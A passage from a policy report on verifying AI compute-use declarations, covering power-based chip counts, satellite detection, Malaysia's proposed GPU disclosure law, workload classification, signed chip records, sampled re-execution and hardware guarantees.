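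An authority can estimate the number of active chips at a site by dividing its electricity use by the power used per chip. If the meter at the site's grid connection shows 70 megawatts, dividing by 1.4 kilowatts gives 50,000 active chips. However, the power per chip is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* uses about 1 kilowatt per H100, a figure taken from an Nvidia server. With that figure, the same meter reading would imply 70,000 chips, and the owner would face questions about 20,000 nonexistent chips.

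#### Cooling

If computing equipment uses 1.1 kilowatts per chip, the whole site uses 1.32 kilowatts per chip with 20 per cent overhead and 1.65 with 50 per cent. A reading of 70 megawatts could then indicate between 42,000 and 53,000 chips. Overhead also varies with the weather, because chillers use more electricity when it is hot. An owner who meters the computing halls separately from the cooling plant can remove most of this uncertainty, if the authority trusts the second meter.

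#### Chip generation

Newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page on one of Google's data centres in Nebraska, estimates that the site has the computing power of 199,000 H100s, with 237 megawatts of computing equipment. It projects the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, which would cut the power per H100-equivalent from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44.

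The example data centre has about 54 megawatts for computing equipment. That would support the equivalent of 45,000 H100s at Omaha's current efficiency and about 123,000 at the projected efficiency. An owner who replaced the old chips without reporting it could more than double the site's computing capacity with no change in electricity use, and the new chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than four weeks. So an authority can't work out a site's computing capacity from a meter reading without knowing which chips are there.

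#### Idle chips

Epoch AI says that data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At 70 per cent, the example data centre would average 49 megawatts, and an authority that divided this by 1.4 kilowatts would conclude that it had 35,000 chips. The authority could better estimate the number of chips from the site's peak demand, and the chip-hours used from its total consumption.

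Idle chips still draw some power, which makes electricity use a less precise check on reported compute. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an idle A100, the predecessor of the H100, at between 63 and 96 watts. An A100 draws at most 400 watts, so five idle chips can use as much power as one running at its maximum.

#### Other loads

A site's main electricity meter records the power used by storage, ordinary servers, lighting and other tenants in the building, as well as by the AI chips. Baker and colleagues point out that each additional kind of equipment behind a meter needs its own estimate, and each estimate adds error. Metering only the AI chips would avoid this, but it takes thousands of devices, some of them inside the servers, while a whole site needs only a few standard meters.

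### What a 10 per cent error can hide

Given the ranges above, estimating the number of active chips to within 10 per cent would be a good result, but in the example the authority could still miss 5,000 chips. Running for a year at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is three times the compute that Belfield attributes to GPT-4 but below the American threshold. With an error of 16 per cent, the authority could miss 8,000 chips, enough for a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

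The margin grows with the size of the site. At a data centre with 500,000 H100s, 10 per cent is 50,000 chips, as many as the whole example site has, and they would need only 58 days for the run. Whole-site power readings can therefore miss the most chips at the largest sites, which are also the best able to do a frontier run.

By the same calculation, a meter can expose a false claim that chips were idle only if it involves a large share of the site's chips. In the specimen report in the previous section, the owner declared 7.4 million chip-hours as idle or under repair. If those chips had been training, the site would have used at most 7 per cent more electricity than the report implied, which is within the margin of error. If an owner declared half of the site idle and the meter showed the whole site running at full power, no reasonable allowance for cooling would explain the difference.

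A power reading can also make an honest report look false, because it includes the energy used for recalculation, and the European Commission lets developers leave recalculation out of their compute totals. The authority needs to ask for totals with and without recalculation.

### Bills, grid connections and images from space

#### Utility records

An electricity bill shows total consumption and often peak demand, and the supplier has no obvious reason to misreport them. The example data centre would use about 150 gigawatt-hours if it ran at full load for 90 days. A bill for 75 gigawatt-hours could mean that half its chips were switched off, missing or not yet installed, and the authority would have to find out which.

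The grid connection is weaker evidence because a site may draw less power than its connection allows. Free Malaysia Today's *Tarif air tak akan naik semata-mata untuk tampung pusat data* (2025) reports that data centre companies in Malaysia had signed supply agreements for more than 7,000 megawatts with Tenaga Nasional, the national utility. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would run about five million H100s, far more than anyone suggests Malaysia has. Much of the capacity is for unfinished buildings, and some is for ordinary computing.

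Electricity bills also miss power that a site generates itself. Baker and colleagues warn inspectors to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. Some AI data centres now have their own gas turbines, which emit nitrogen dioxide that satellites can detect. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used satellite readings of this gas over the power plant of Colossus 2, xAI's very large data centre. The researchers calibrated their method against instruments in the chimneys of seven US power plants. Emissions at Colossus 2 rose more slowly than the number of installed turbines, which suggests that only part of the plant was running. Satellite readings can therefore help check activity without access to the site, but estimating electricity from emissions adds an error that carries into any estimate of the number of chips.

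#### Satellite images

A large data centre is hard to hide, mainly because of its cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites from news reports and images, then combine the images with permits and company disclosures to estimate power and computing capacity. They have covered sites in several countries, including two in Johor, Malaysia.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* claims that the combined evidence gives capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". But TechSpot reported the researchers' warning that an estimate from the cooling equipment can vary by as much as a factor of two, depending on fan speed. Both statements can be true if most of the precision comes from permits and company filings. Where a government publishes no permits, or an owner has reason to falsify them, the wider margin applies. If an authority knew only that the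 example site could draw between 50 and 100 megawatts, the site could have anywhere from 36,000 to 71,000 H100s.

A second analyst would also find it hard to repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images. To challenge a recipient with such an estimate, a government would need a method that the recipient's own experts could check.

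Other researchers start from the size of the building. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) did this and found that images and maps can be too old to show some new data centres. Floor area is also a poor guide to what is inside, because an AI hall can use many times more power per square metre than an ordinary one.

Small data centres can escape detection by satellite. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that sorts images of buildings into data centres and others. In his sample, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Above that size, a data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a small building. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits in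 a shipping container.

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10 megawatts can power about 7,000 H100s, which could do roughly 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. For chips of that generation, the smallest site a satellite reliably finds is therefore close to the smallest that could do a reportable run by itself. This match will not last, because more efficient chips will fit the same run into a smaller building. It also assumes that nobody is hiding sites. The paper concludes that, with deliberate concealment, one cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

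#### Heat and steady demand

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. A thermal image therefore measures much the same thing as the electricity meter, but less precisely, and it leaves the same uncertainty about what the machines are doing. It is still useful when the authority has no access to the meter, or when a warm roof casts doubt on an owner's claim that a building is empty.

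Utilities can look for customers whose demand hardly changes between day and night, which is typical of data centres, and inspectors could use a list of these customers to decide where to look first. The list would also include cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories, which typically have steady demand too. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with an estimated capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

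### When the owner is trying to deceive the meter

The errors described so far come from not knowing enough about the site, and an authority could reduce them by learning more. An owner who wants to hide a run can also choose how the chips use energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested how much work an owner could hide this way on A100s. They measured the largest hidden computation that a power reading could not rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format.

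The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the format of the numbers and on their values, because multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors. An owner can do the declared work on data that takes little energy to process, then use the energy saved for something else. The metered total then looks the same as if the owner had done only the declared work, on data that takes more energy. In a demonstration, the hidden work came to 41 per cent of the machine's capacity, and the researchers' worst case was 116 per cent. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster.

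The authority could shrink this margin to a worst case of about 6 per cent of a machine's full capacity if it could repeat the declared work on its own machines, observe the chips' clock speed and make several further assumptions about the hidden job. Nobody can yet observe the clock speed in a way that an inspector could trust. Even at 6 per cent, hidden work could reach 9 × 10²⁵ operations in a year if that margin held across the example data centre, which the paper does not claim.

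Kimpson and colleagues tested individual chips and give no figure for a whole facility, where the owner can also shift work between thousands of machines. They took readings from the chip's own sensor, whereas a meter on the supply cable would also pick up cooling and conversion losses. Both differences make the problem harder for the authority. Recognising the kind of work seems a little more feasible than measuring its amount. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of training at the site's main meter, but tests its method only on simulated power readings.

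### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia may be the first country to use these checks on buyers of American AI chips. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a proposed law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which draws on the national news agency Bernama, adds that the government wants to know who operates each site and where it is. Of 117 approved data centre projects, 55 had begun operating. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes the law only as one the government was considering.

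Later in November the minister announced a narrower plan, under which the duty would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). As of December 2026, the duty is not in force. The Digital Ministry is drafting a wider bill on data centres and expects to bring it to parliament in 2027 if the government approves. The Investment, Trade and Industry Ministry, which Johari heads, does not yet have details of the data centres' China-based customers. Operators did not previously have to disclose them, and most have promised their clients confidentiality.

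Malaysia already controls the export, transit and transshipment of American high-performance AI chips. The Straits Times dates those requirements to July 2026, but The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) and Reuters date them to July 2025. The new plan responds to a gap in these controls. The minister said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them.

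#### Can power use reveal the number of chips?

Within two days, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* objected to the plan, arguing that working out the number of chips from power use was "virtually impossible" (as quoted by The Vanguard USA). Chips draw 700 or 1,000 watts depending on the model, servers and cooling also differ, and a company may import chips months before installing them. The minister had also not said whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

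A site that draws 70 megawatts has between 42,000 and 53,000 chips if each chip uses 700 watts, allowing 400 watts per chip for the rest of the server and using the range of cooling overheads that Epoch AI gives. With 1,000-watt chips, it has between 33,000 and 42,000. Somebody who knows only the meter reading can therefore say only that the site has between 33,000 and 53,000 chips. Idle chips, other tenants or a secret change of chip generation would make the estimate even less certain.

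But Malaysia would also have operators' declarations of their GPU imports, so officials could use the meter reading to check a stated number, which is easier than estimating one. Suppose an operator has imported 50,000 H100s and re-exported half of them. Peak demand would be about 35 megawatts instead of the 70 implied by the declaration, and neither cooling nor ordinary idleness explains a gap of that size at peak. The operator might say that the missing chips were still in their boxes, but an official could check this in an afternoon by asking to see them.

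The power figures would not reveal a smaller diversion. If the operator had re-exported 2,500 chips, peak demand would fall by 3.5 megawatts, or 5 per cent, which is well within the margin of error. But 2,500 H100s have a combined TPP of about 40 million, more than three times the level at which a supplier needs a US licence to serve restricted companies. Tom's Hardware is therefore right that the plan needs physical audits. The power figures would mostly help to decide which sites to audit first.

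Limiting the plan to US-controlled chips makes the comparison less reliable. The electricity figure would cover the whole site, but the chip figure would leave out every GPU that US rules do not control. If the example site drew 77 megawatts instead of 70, its owner could attribute the extra 7 to exempt GPUs, though that is enough power for 5,000 undeclared H100s. The law could close this gap without a full inventory of exempt chips by asking each operator for those chips' total power draw and metering the controlled chips on a separate circuit.

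Two other Malaysian policies may make the power figures easier to interpret, though neither has that purpose. The government has restricted new data centres unrelated to AI, so fewer new sites will mix AI with other computing. The prime minister told parliament that he expects the restriction to last almost two years (pv magazine, *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns*, 2026). The trade minister also wants operators to pay for power that they reserve but do not use. Malaysiakini, a news site, reports that this is meant to stop them from booking supply one to three years before they need it. If it works, the size of a site's grid connection will be a better guide to the equipment inside.

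The disclosures the minister has described would give Malaysia a count of chips and a rough measure of their use, which is enough for the first two steps of compute accounting. They do not include chip-hours by customer or any notice of training runs. A data centre in Johor could report its imports and electricity use accurately, pass every check described here, and use the year for a training run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP without having to report it.

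## Checking reports with measurements taken at the chip

An authority can learn little from chip counts and electricity bills about what a site's chips were doing. To find out, it has to look at how the chips behave while they work. Workload classification means inferring from power draw, memory use or network traffic whether chips are training a model, serving one or doing something else. Several researchers tested it in 2026, and most also tried disguising the work, as an owner might.

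### How training differs from serving

Training repeats a forward pass, a backward pass and an update to the parameters many thousands of times. Serving needs only forward passes, so training on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic, and roughly three times as much energy, as running only a forward pass on it.

The cycle also gives training a rhythm. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found the update the easiest phase to recognise. The chip's current dips briefly during the update, probably because the chip is waiting for memory. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange corrections. The whole cluster's power drops by about 30 per cent and recovers roughly once a second, according to the published measurements used for the simulation in *Detecting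 AI Training in Datacentre Power*. During serving, power rises and falls irregularly, because requests arrive at random and the software adds them to a running batch and removes them at every step.

A training job also tends to allocate its memory early and keep it allocated. Heavy traffic between chips is another sign of training, but it stays inside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that an outside observer would see only occasional downloads of data and uploads of saved models, which an owner can hide.

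Some serving looks like training. A model reads the whole prompt, then generates the answer piece by piece. Memory speed limits the generating stage, but reading keeps the chip's arithmetic units about as busy as training does. A company that sets servers aside for reading prompts, or runs thousands of test questions through a model overnight, produces long periods of regular work that uses a lot of power. This similarity caused false alarms in one of the experiments below.

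### Who takes the readings

Telemetry means the readings that a chip or its server produces while working. Nvidia's standard management software reports nine of them, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory in use, without slowing the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a study in which a more detailed tool made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

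How far an authority can trust telemetry depends on who controls the server. Telemetry is fairly good evidence about a cloud customer, who can't change the readings because the cloud company runs the system software. It is poor evidence about a company that owns its chips, because that company runs the software itself and could send invented readings or replay readings from a day when it was only serving models to users. In the example data centre, the owner could send accurate readings for its customers and false ones for its own training run.

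An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem, but somebody has to install it and guard it.

| Signal | Who takes the reading | What falsifying it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Software on the server | Control of the server's software |
| Traffic between chips | The owner's network equipment, unless an inspector adds a tap | Control of that equipment |
| Current in a chip's power cable | An inspector's probe | Changing the work itself, or tampering with the probe |
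| Power at the site's meter | A utility or an inspector | Changing the work, or smoothing the supply with stored energy |

### Classifying work from telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200, a newer data-centre chip than the H100. Of these, 867 trained a model, 352 served one and 185 did other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. The recordings cover about 117 chip-hours, with each signal read once a second. The researchers fitted a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to label each half-minute as training or not.

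The classifier correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of the 30-second intervals in runs that were not used to build it. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training intervals and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the others as training.

It also worked well on chips it had not been trained on. The researchers left one chip model at a time out of training and tested on it, and accuracy on undisguised work never fell below 99.4 per cent. A classifier fitted to a single consumer card did much worse, often scoring below 50 per cent on data-centre chips. An authority would therefore need recordings from varied hardware, but not necessarily from the recipient's own model of chip. All nine models came from Nvidia, so the result may not hold for chips designed by Google or Huawei.

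Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier, adding the new disguises to its data after each round. To test how it would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they left one family of disguises out of the data and tested the classifier on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2 per cent when the disguise had been designed without inside knowledge. The classifier caught between 43 and 87 per cent of disguises designed by people who had studied it. Once it was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every use of that disguise.

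An authority therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret and update it often. This conflicts with a recipient's wish to see how the authority reached its verdict.

Training spread over several chips was harder to hide because the exchange of data between chips leaves further traces in the readings. The classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it in each of the four families the researchers tried. But their largest machine had eight chips, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. All the results also assume that nobody has altered the telemetry, which is the hardest assumption to secure when the chip owner controls it.

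### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp put the sensor outside the owner's control. They clamped a current probe, a coil that senses the magnetic field around a cable, onto the power supply of one H200 and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, each serving and training in three ways, and 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle chip.

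The classifier sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55 per cent. With only 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still about 95 per cent, so an inspector could probably use a cheaper recorder.

The researchers made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They fitted the classifier to three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training for three of the disguises, and 48 to 88 per cent for the one that buried small updates in a long stretch of serving. Adding a rule that detects the dip in current at each update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The researchers tuned the rule to raise no extra alarms on their own ordinary recordings, so it might raise some at a new site.

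Every disguise slowed training, by between 28 and 69 per cent in the models where the slowdown was measured. If the same losses applied to a large cluster, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP that would otherwise occupy the example data centre for 58 days would take between 81 and 189 days, giving inspectors more time to notice it.

The study used only one chip, and its serving recordings cover only prompt reading, not the generation of answers. A later paper, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), suggests that these limits matter. It tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings, also from an H200. The classifier fitted to disguised training labelled every window of honest prompt reading as training. The one fitted only to ordinary work wrongly flagged just 2.4 per cent of the prompt reading, but it missed one hidden training run completely.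 An inspector using either classifier would not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

### Comparing the current with recordings of declared work

The alternative, which Scher and Thiergart had outlined earlier, needs no examples of training. Inspectors record the chips doing each kind of work the recipient has declared, then flag anything that looks different. Kimpson tested this on 23.4 hours of electrical current readings from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters.

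The declared work was generating answers, reading prompts and idling. Kimpson fitted a model only to recordings of these three activities and used separate recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold. The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, under five kinds of disguise. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the windows in which the chip was generating answers and 0.1 per cent of those in which it was idle.

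Kimpson also ran the check as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within work declared as serving, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm figure is weaker than it looks, because the chip was idle for more than eight of the hours. The monitor raised no alarms during honest serving, but that part of the test lasted less than half an hour. So short a test can't rule out about six false alarms an hour on a single chip, let alone show that the method would be manageable at a site with 50,000 chips.

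#### When the recordings are wrong

The recordings are also the easiest part to attack, because inspectors make them on the recipient's own chips. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the monitor will usually raise an alarm whenever the chip does it. When idle time was left out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the idle period. Everyone would notice such an omission and could correct it.

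The failure is worse if the recipient trains during the recording session, because the monitor then classifies training as normal and raises no alarm. Kimpson found that adding a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold made the monitor miss one of the hidden runs.

Inspectors would have to watch the recording session and spread it over several days. In an exploratory test, a check based on about four minutes of recordings from one session flagged 29 per cent of the honest answer generation on other days. Inspectors should also run a known training job from time to time to see whether the monitor reacts. This job has to resemble the kind of training that someone would try to hide. An ordinary job can mislead inspectors, since the partly blinded monitor still caught more than 99 per cent of ordinary training.

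An alarm from this check means only that the chip did something outside the declaration, so the method suits a compute-use report that lists every kind of work. A company serving one or two models could write such a list. The example data centre would struggle to, because it rents chips to firms whose work changes from week to week. Nobody has tested how well the method works with long lists.

### From one chip to a whole cluster

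An inspector does not need to put a probe on every chip. Suppose 5,000 of the example data centre's 50,000 chips are being used for a secret training run. If the inspector put probes on 30 randomly chosen chips, there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one of them was in the run. But the owner can see the probes and could keep the run on other chips, so the inspector would have to move the probes without notice.

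A meter on the whole site's power supply avoids that difficulty, if the once-a-second rhythm of training is still visible there. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a tracker that follows the drift, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. On simulated five-minute readings, the tracker detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with false alarms on 1 per cent of readings without training.

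The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When the researchers averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32 per cent. An ordinary electricity meter that stores one figure every 15 minutes would be useless for this.

Only one of eight kinds of disguise regularly defeated the tracker. Its strongest form hid 73 per cent of the five-minute readings, but over a full day the tracker still caught 87 per cent of the runs, while falsely flagging about one honest day in a thousand. Longer monitoring would have caught hardly any of the remaining runs. In a test on a very small model, this disguise required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same quality. If that also held for large models, the owner would need almost twice as many unexplained chip-hours, which compute accounting is meant to make scarce.

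The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but the researchers built the serving part themselves and have not checked it against a real site. They also list harmless causes of a similar rhythm, such as servers that only read prompts, large batches of test questions and the chips' own power management. Batteries that smooth a site's demand to help the grid could remove the rhythm altogether.

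These classifiers also do not measure the size of a run. A recipient would trigger the tracker by fine-tuning small models, even if it is allowed to do so without reporting. To compare a run with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, an authority must still estimate how many chips were used for training and for how long, and then apply the counting formula.

### Records that the chip signs

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 scheme relies on records that the chips keep. At intervals, the chip's firmware, or built-in software, stores a hash of the model parameters in its memory. A hash is a short string of digits that anyone with the same data can recompute, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. If the chip signs the hash with a secret key stored in the hardware, an inspector can confirm which chip made the record and match it to a training run that the owner has declared. A hash that matches no declared run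 would point to a hidden one.

Signatures could protect telemetry too. Rahman and Tajdari say this would require a path from the chip's counters to the monitor that the owner's software can't alter, signatures that stop anyone from resending old readings, and proof that the monitoring program is genuine. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that such tamper-resistant telemetry does not yet exist.

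Some of the technology needed for these measurements already exists. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe secure areas in processors that can prove which software a machine has loaded. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using them in 2025 to build credible records of how a developer trained a model. Many devices accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so adding a logging function to an Nvidia chip would need substantial help from Nvidia, and both the authority and the recipient would have to trust Nvidia's code. Petrie and Aarne add that an attacker with physical access to a device can sometimes bypass the signature check.

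Other signed records come from ordinary software. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a training platform that signs a list of the data, settings and finished model for each job. Anyone can later check that the list is unchanged, but they have to trust the platform's operator that it was accurate when signed. The prototype can train models on images and tables, but not large language models.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves the data centre, without modifying the chips. Passive optical splitters would send both sides a copy of the same signal, so neither would have to trust the other's processor. The recipient would keep the underlying data. An auditor could later pick any fingerprint, request the data behind it and have a secure facility repeat the computation. If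 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record 96 per cent of the time, however many records there were in total.

This is meant to keep the results of a hidden run from leaving the site unnoticed, but it would not stop the run itself. It works only if guards also stop people from carrying out drives or laying other cables. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

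### Re-running part of the declared work

Shavit's scheme also has the authority repeat parts of a training run to see whether it happened as the developer described. Later researchers have worked out the procedure in more detail:

1. During training, the owner saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals, notes which data the model processed between snapshots, and sends the authority fingerprints of these records.
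2. The authority then chooses some of the intervals at random.
3. The owner hands over the snapshots and data for those intervals.
4. The authority starts from the opening snapshot, repeats the training steps and compares its result with the owner's closing snapshot.

The verifier should choose the sample only after the owner has submitted the fingerprints, because an owner who knew the sample in advance could prepare honest records for those intervals alone. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientific work, the random choice depends on a number that does not exist until after that submission, such as one from the next entry in a public blockchain. The owner can then delete the snapshots that the verifier did not choose. *OVIG* (2026) applies the same idea to companies that train models for paying customers. A committee repeats a random part of the work, and the company is paid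 only if every sampled part passes.

Two honest runs of the same computation rarely match to the last digit, because chips round numbers in slightly different orders. *SciCheck* therefore compares the gap between the two results with the distance the parameters moved during the interval. An authority would have to agree in advance how large a gap is acceptable. A limit that is too loose would let a cheat substitute work that takes less compute, and one that is too strict would reject honest runs.

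#### What it would cost

The chance of catching a false record depends on the share of intervals that are false, f, and the number that the authority checks, k:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of the intervals are false, checking 60 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval. In the specimen report, 35,000 chips trained a model with 500 billion parameters for 90 days. If the owner saved a snapshot every hour, repeating 60 intervals would take 2.1 million chip-hours, or almost three months on 1,000 H100s. With a snapshot every ten minutes, it would take about 15 days. Each snapshot would take up about five terabytes if the training software keeps two 32-bit averages for every parameter, as is common. Saving every ten minutes instead of every hour would therefore increase the storage needed from about 11,000 terabytes to 65,000, unless the authority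 drew its sample during the run and let the owner delete the rest.

#### What it would prove

Passing the check is strong evidence that the declared run took place. It does not directly show whether there was a second run, but it provides the proof of use needed for compute accounting. The authority also has to examine the first snapshot. If that snapshot is neither random starting numbers nor a published model that the owner has named, the owner may have left months of earlier training out of the report.

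Re-running the declared work also makes power readings more useful, because the authority can measure how much energy that work should have needed. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, this cuts the computation that could be hidden despite power readings from 116 per cent of a machine's capacity to 34 per cent if the chip's clock speed is known, but only to about 100 per cent if it is not.

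The authority must trust its own machines, and the recipient must trust the authority with its data and parameters or agree on a neutral facility to hold them. The published procedures use methods that ordinary engineers could apply today, but no authority is known to have used them on a frontier run.

### Guarantees built into the hardware

Petrie and Aarne propose adding two components to AI chips: a small "guarantee processor" that would monitor the chip's operation and check it against agreed rules, and a sealed enclosure that would reveal any tampering. Revealing tampering is enough for reporting, but to enforce a limit on future use, the enclosure would also have to disable the chip if someone broke in.

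The guarantee processor could count the operations in a training run across many chips and confirm only that the total stayed below a threshold, without the recipient having to reveal its model or data. Reporting thresholds use the same count, and measuring it this way would not rely on the recipient's arithmetic or on an outside estimate of utilisation.

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions:

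- Building them into the chip or its circuit board gives the best security, but takes the longest and needs the manufacturer's cooperation.
- Retrofitting a separate device, for instance by replacing the card that connects the chip to the network, would work on chips already in use. An attacker could detach it more easily.
- New firmware could reach existing chips faster, but relies on whatever security they already have. It could also make a chip stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renewed its permission, which is one source of recipients' fear of back doors.
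- Software on the server is the quickest to write and the easiest to get round.

They allow manufacturers one to four years to change their designs for functions built into the chip. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. If Nvidia began in January 2027, the changeover would be complete between late 2030 and the end of 2034. The example data centre's H100s would never have the functions unless somebody retrofitted them.

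Under the proposal, the system was to be ready for large data centres by 2027. That looks out of reach, since Kimpson and colleagues found no tamper-resistant telemetry a few weeks before 2027 began. The estimate of several years also assumes that a manufacturer has started work, and none is publicly known to have done so.

Checking reports this way would mean trusting the chip's design and manufacture instead of the recipient's software. Petrie and Aarne want the added parts to be open source so that both sides can look for hidden functions, but an open design does not prove that the factory built the chip to match it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of verification methods which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. For this reason, their proposal does not rely on a processor that both sides must trust.

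### The methods compared

| Method | What it can prove | Access it needs | What the authority must trust | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying work from telemetry | That a chip was probably training, but not how large the run was | Readings from the server | The server's software, and so the owner of the chips | Tested on nine Nvidia chip models and machines of up to eight chips |
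| Current probe with a classifier | The same, without relying on the owner's readings | Probes on chips' power cables | The probe and its seal | Tested on one H200; classifiers unreliable on new recordings |
| Current probe with recordings of declared work | That a chip did something undeclared | Probes, and supervised recording of each kind of work | The probe and the recordings | Tested on one H200 with a very small model |
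| Tracking the rhythm at the site's meter | That a site was probably training a model across many chips | A fast meter on the site's supply | The meter, and the absence of equipment that smooths demand | Simulated only |
| Records signed by the chip | Which models a chip held in memory, and when | New firmware and a key in the chip | The chip maker | Secure areas and signed firmware exist; tamper-resistant telemetry does not |
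| Fingerprints of a site's traffic | That data leaving the site came from declared work | Taps on all outside links, and guards | The physical guarding of the site | Design only |
| Re-running random samples | That a declared run happened as described | Snapshots, data and training code, and computing to repeat the work | The authority's own machines and the random draw | Published procedures; no known use on a frontier run |
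| Guarantees built into hardware | That a run stayed below a threshold, without revealing the model | New or retrofitted chips | The chip's design, its factory and its seal | Proposal; about four to eight years to spread once a manufacturer starts |

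## Deciding what to do when a report is missing or does not add up

When a report does not match the chip count, the electricity bill or a measurement taken at the chip, at least one of the figures is wrong. Most possible causes are harmless, so an authority needs a routine for finding the cause before it penalises anyone.

### Innocent causes and how to test them

| Innocent cause | What the authority sees | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
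|---|---|---|---|
| Different counting rules | Two totals for one run that differ by a third, or by a factor of two | A calculation that yields both totals; the same gap in earlier reports | A gap that fits no known counting difference |
| Chips in storage | Less power use than the chip count implies | Boxes with serial numbers that match the invoices; a later date for the power connection | Boxes that the owner can't produce; serial numbers that turn up elsewhere |
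| Broken chips | Less power use than the chip count implies | The maker's records of returned chips | No returns on the maker's books |
| Late filing | No report on the due date | Job logs from the time that match the late report | Lateness only in quarters with high power use |
| Faulty meter | A sudden jump or drop in the reading | A different reading from the utility's own meter for the same days | Agreement between the two meters |
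| Unusual but honest work | Readings that resemble training | Customers' request logs; a repeat of the job with an inspector present | Logs too small for the chip-hours claimed |

The size of the gap is a good place to start. Leaving out recalculation lowers a total by at most a quarter, and confusing 8-bit with 16-bit peak speed changes it by a factor of two. Neither mistake could explain a chip-based count five times the declared total.

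Documents from someone other than the recipient deserve more weight than the recipient's own. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a shipment flown from Malaysia to a Shanghai company in May 2025. The goods were listed on the customs document as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers, and each unit cost $264,108. A clerk might have chosen the wrong words, but the price is far too high for a storage chassis. It fits servers with restricted Nvidia chips, although it doesn't prove that the boxes held any.

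A lack of suspicious trade records is weak evidence that chips have not been moved. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. It says its total is almost certainly too low.

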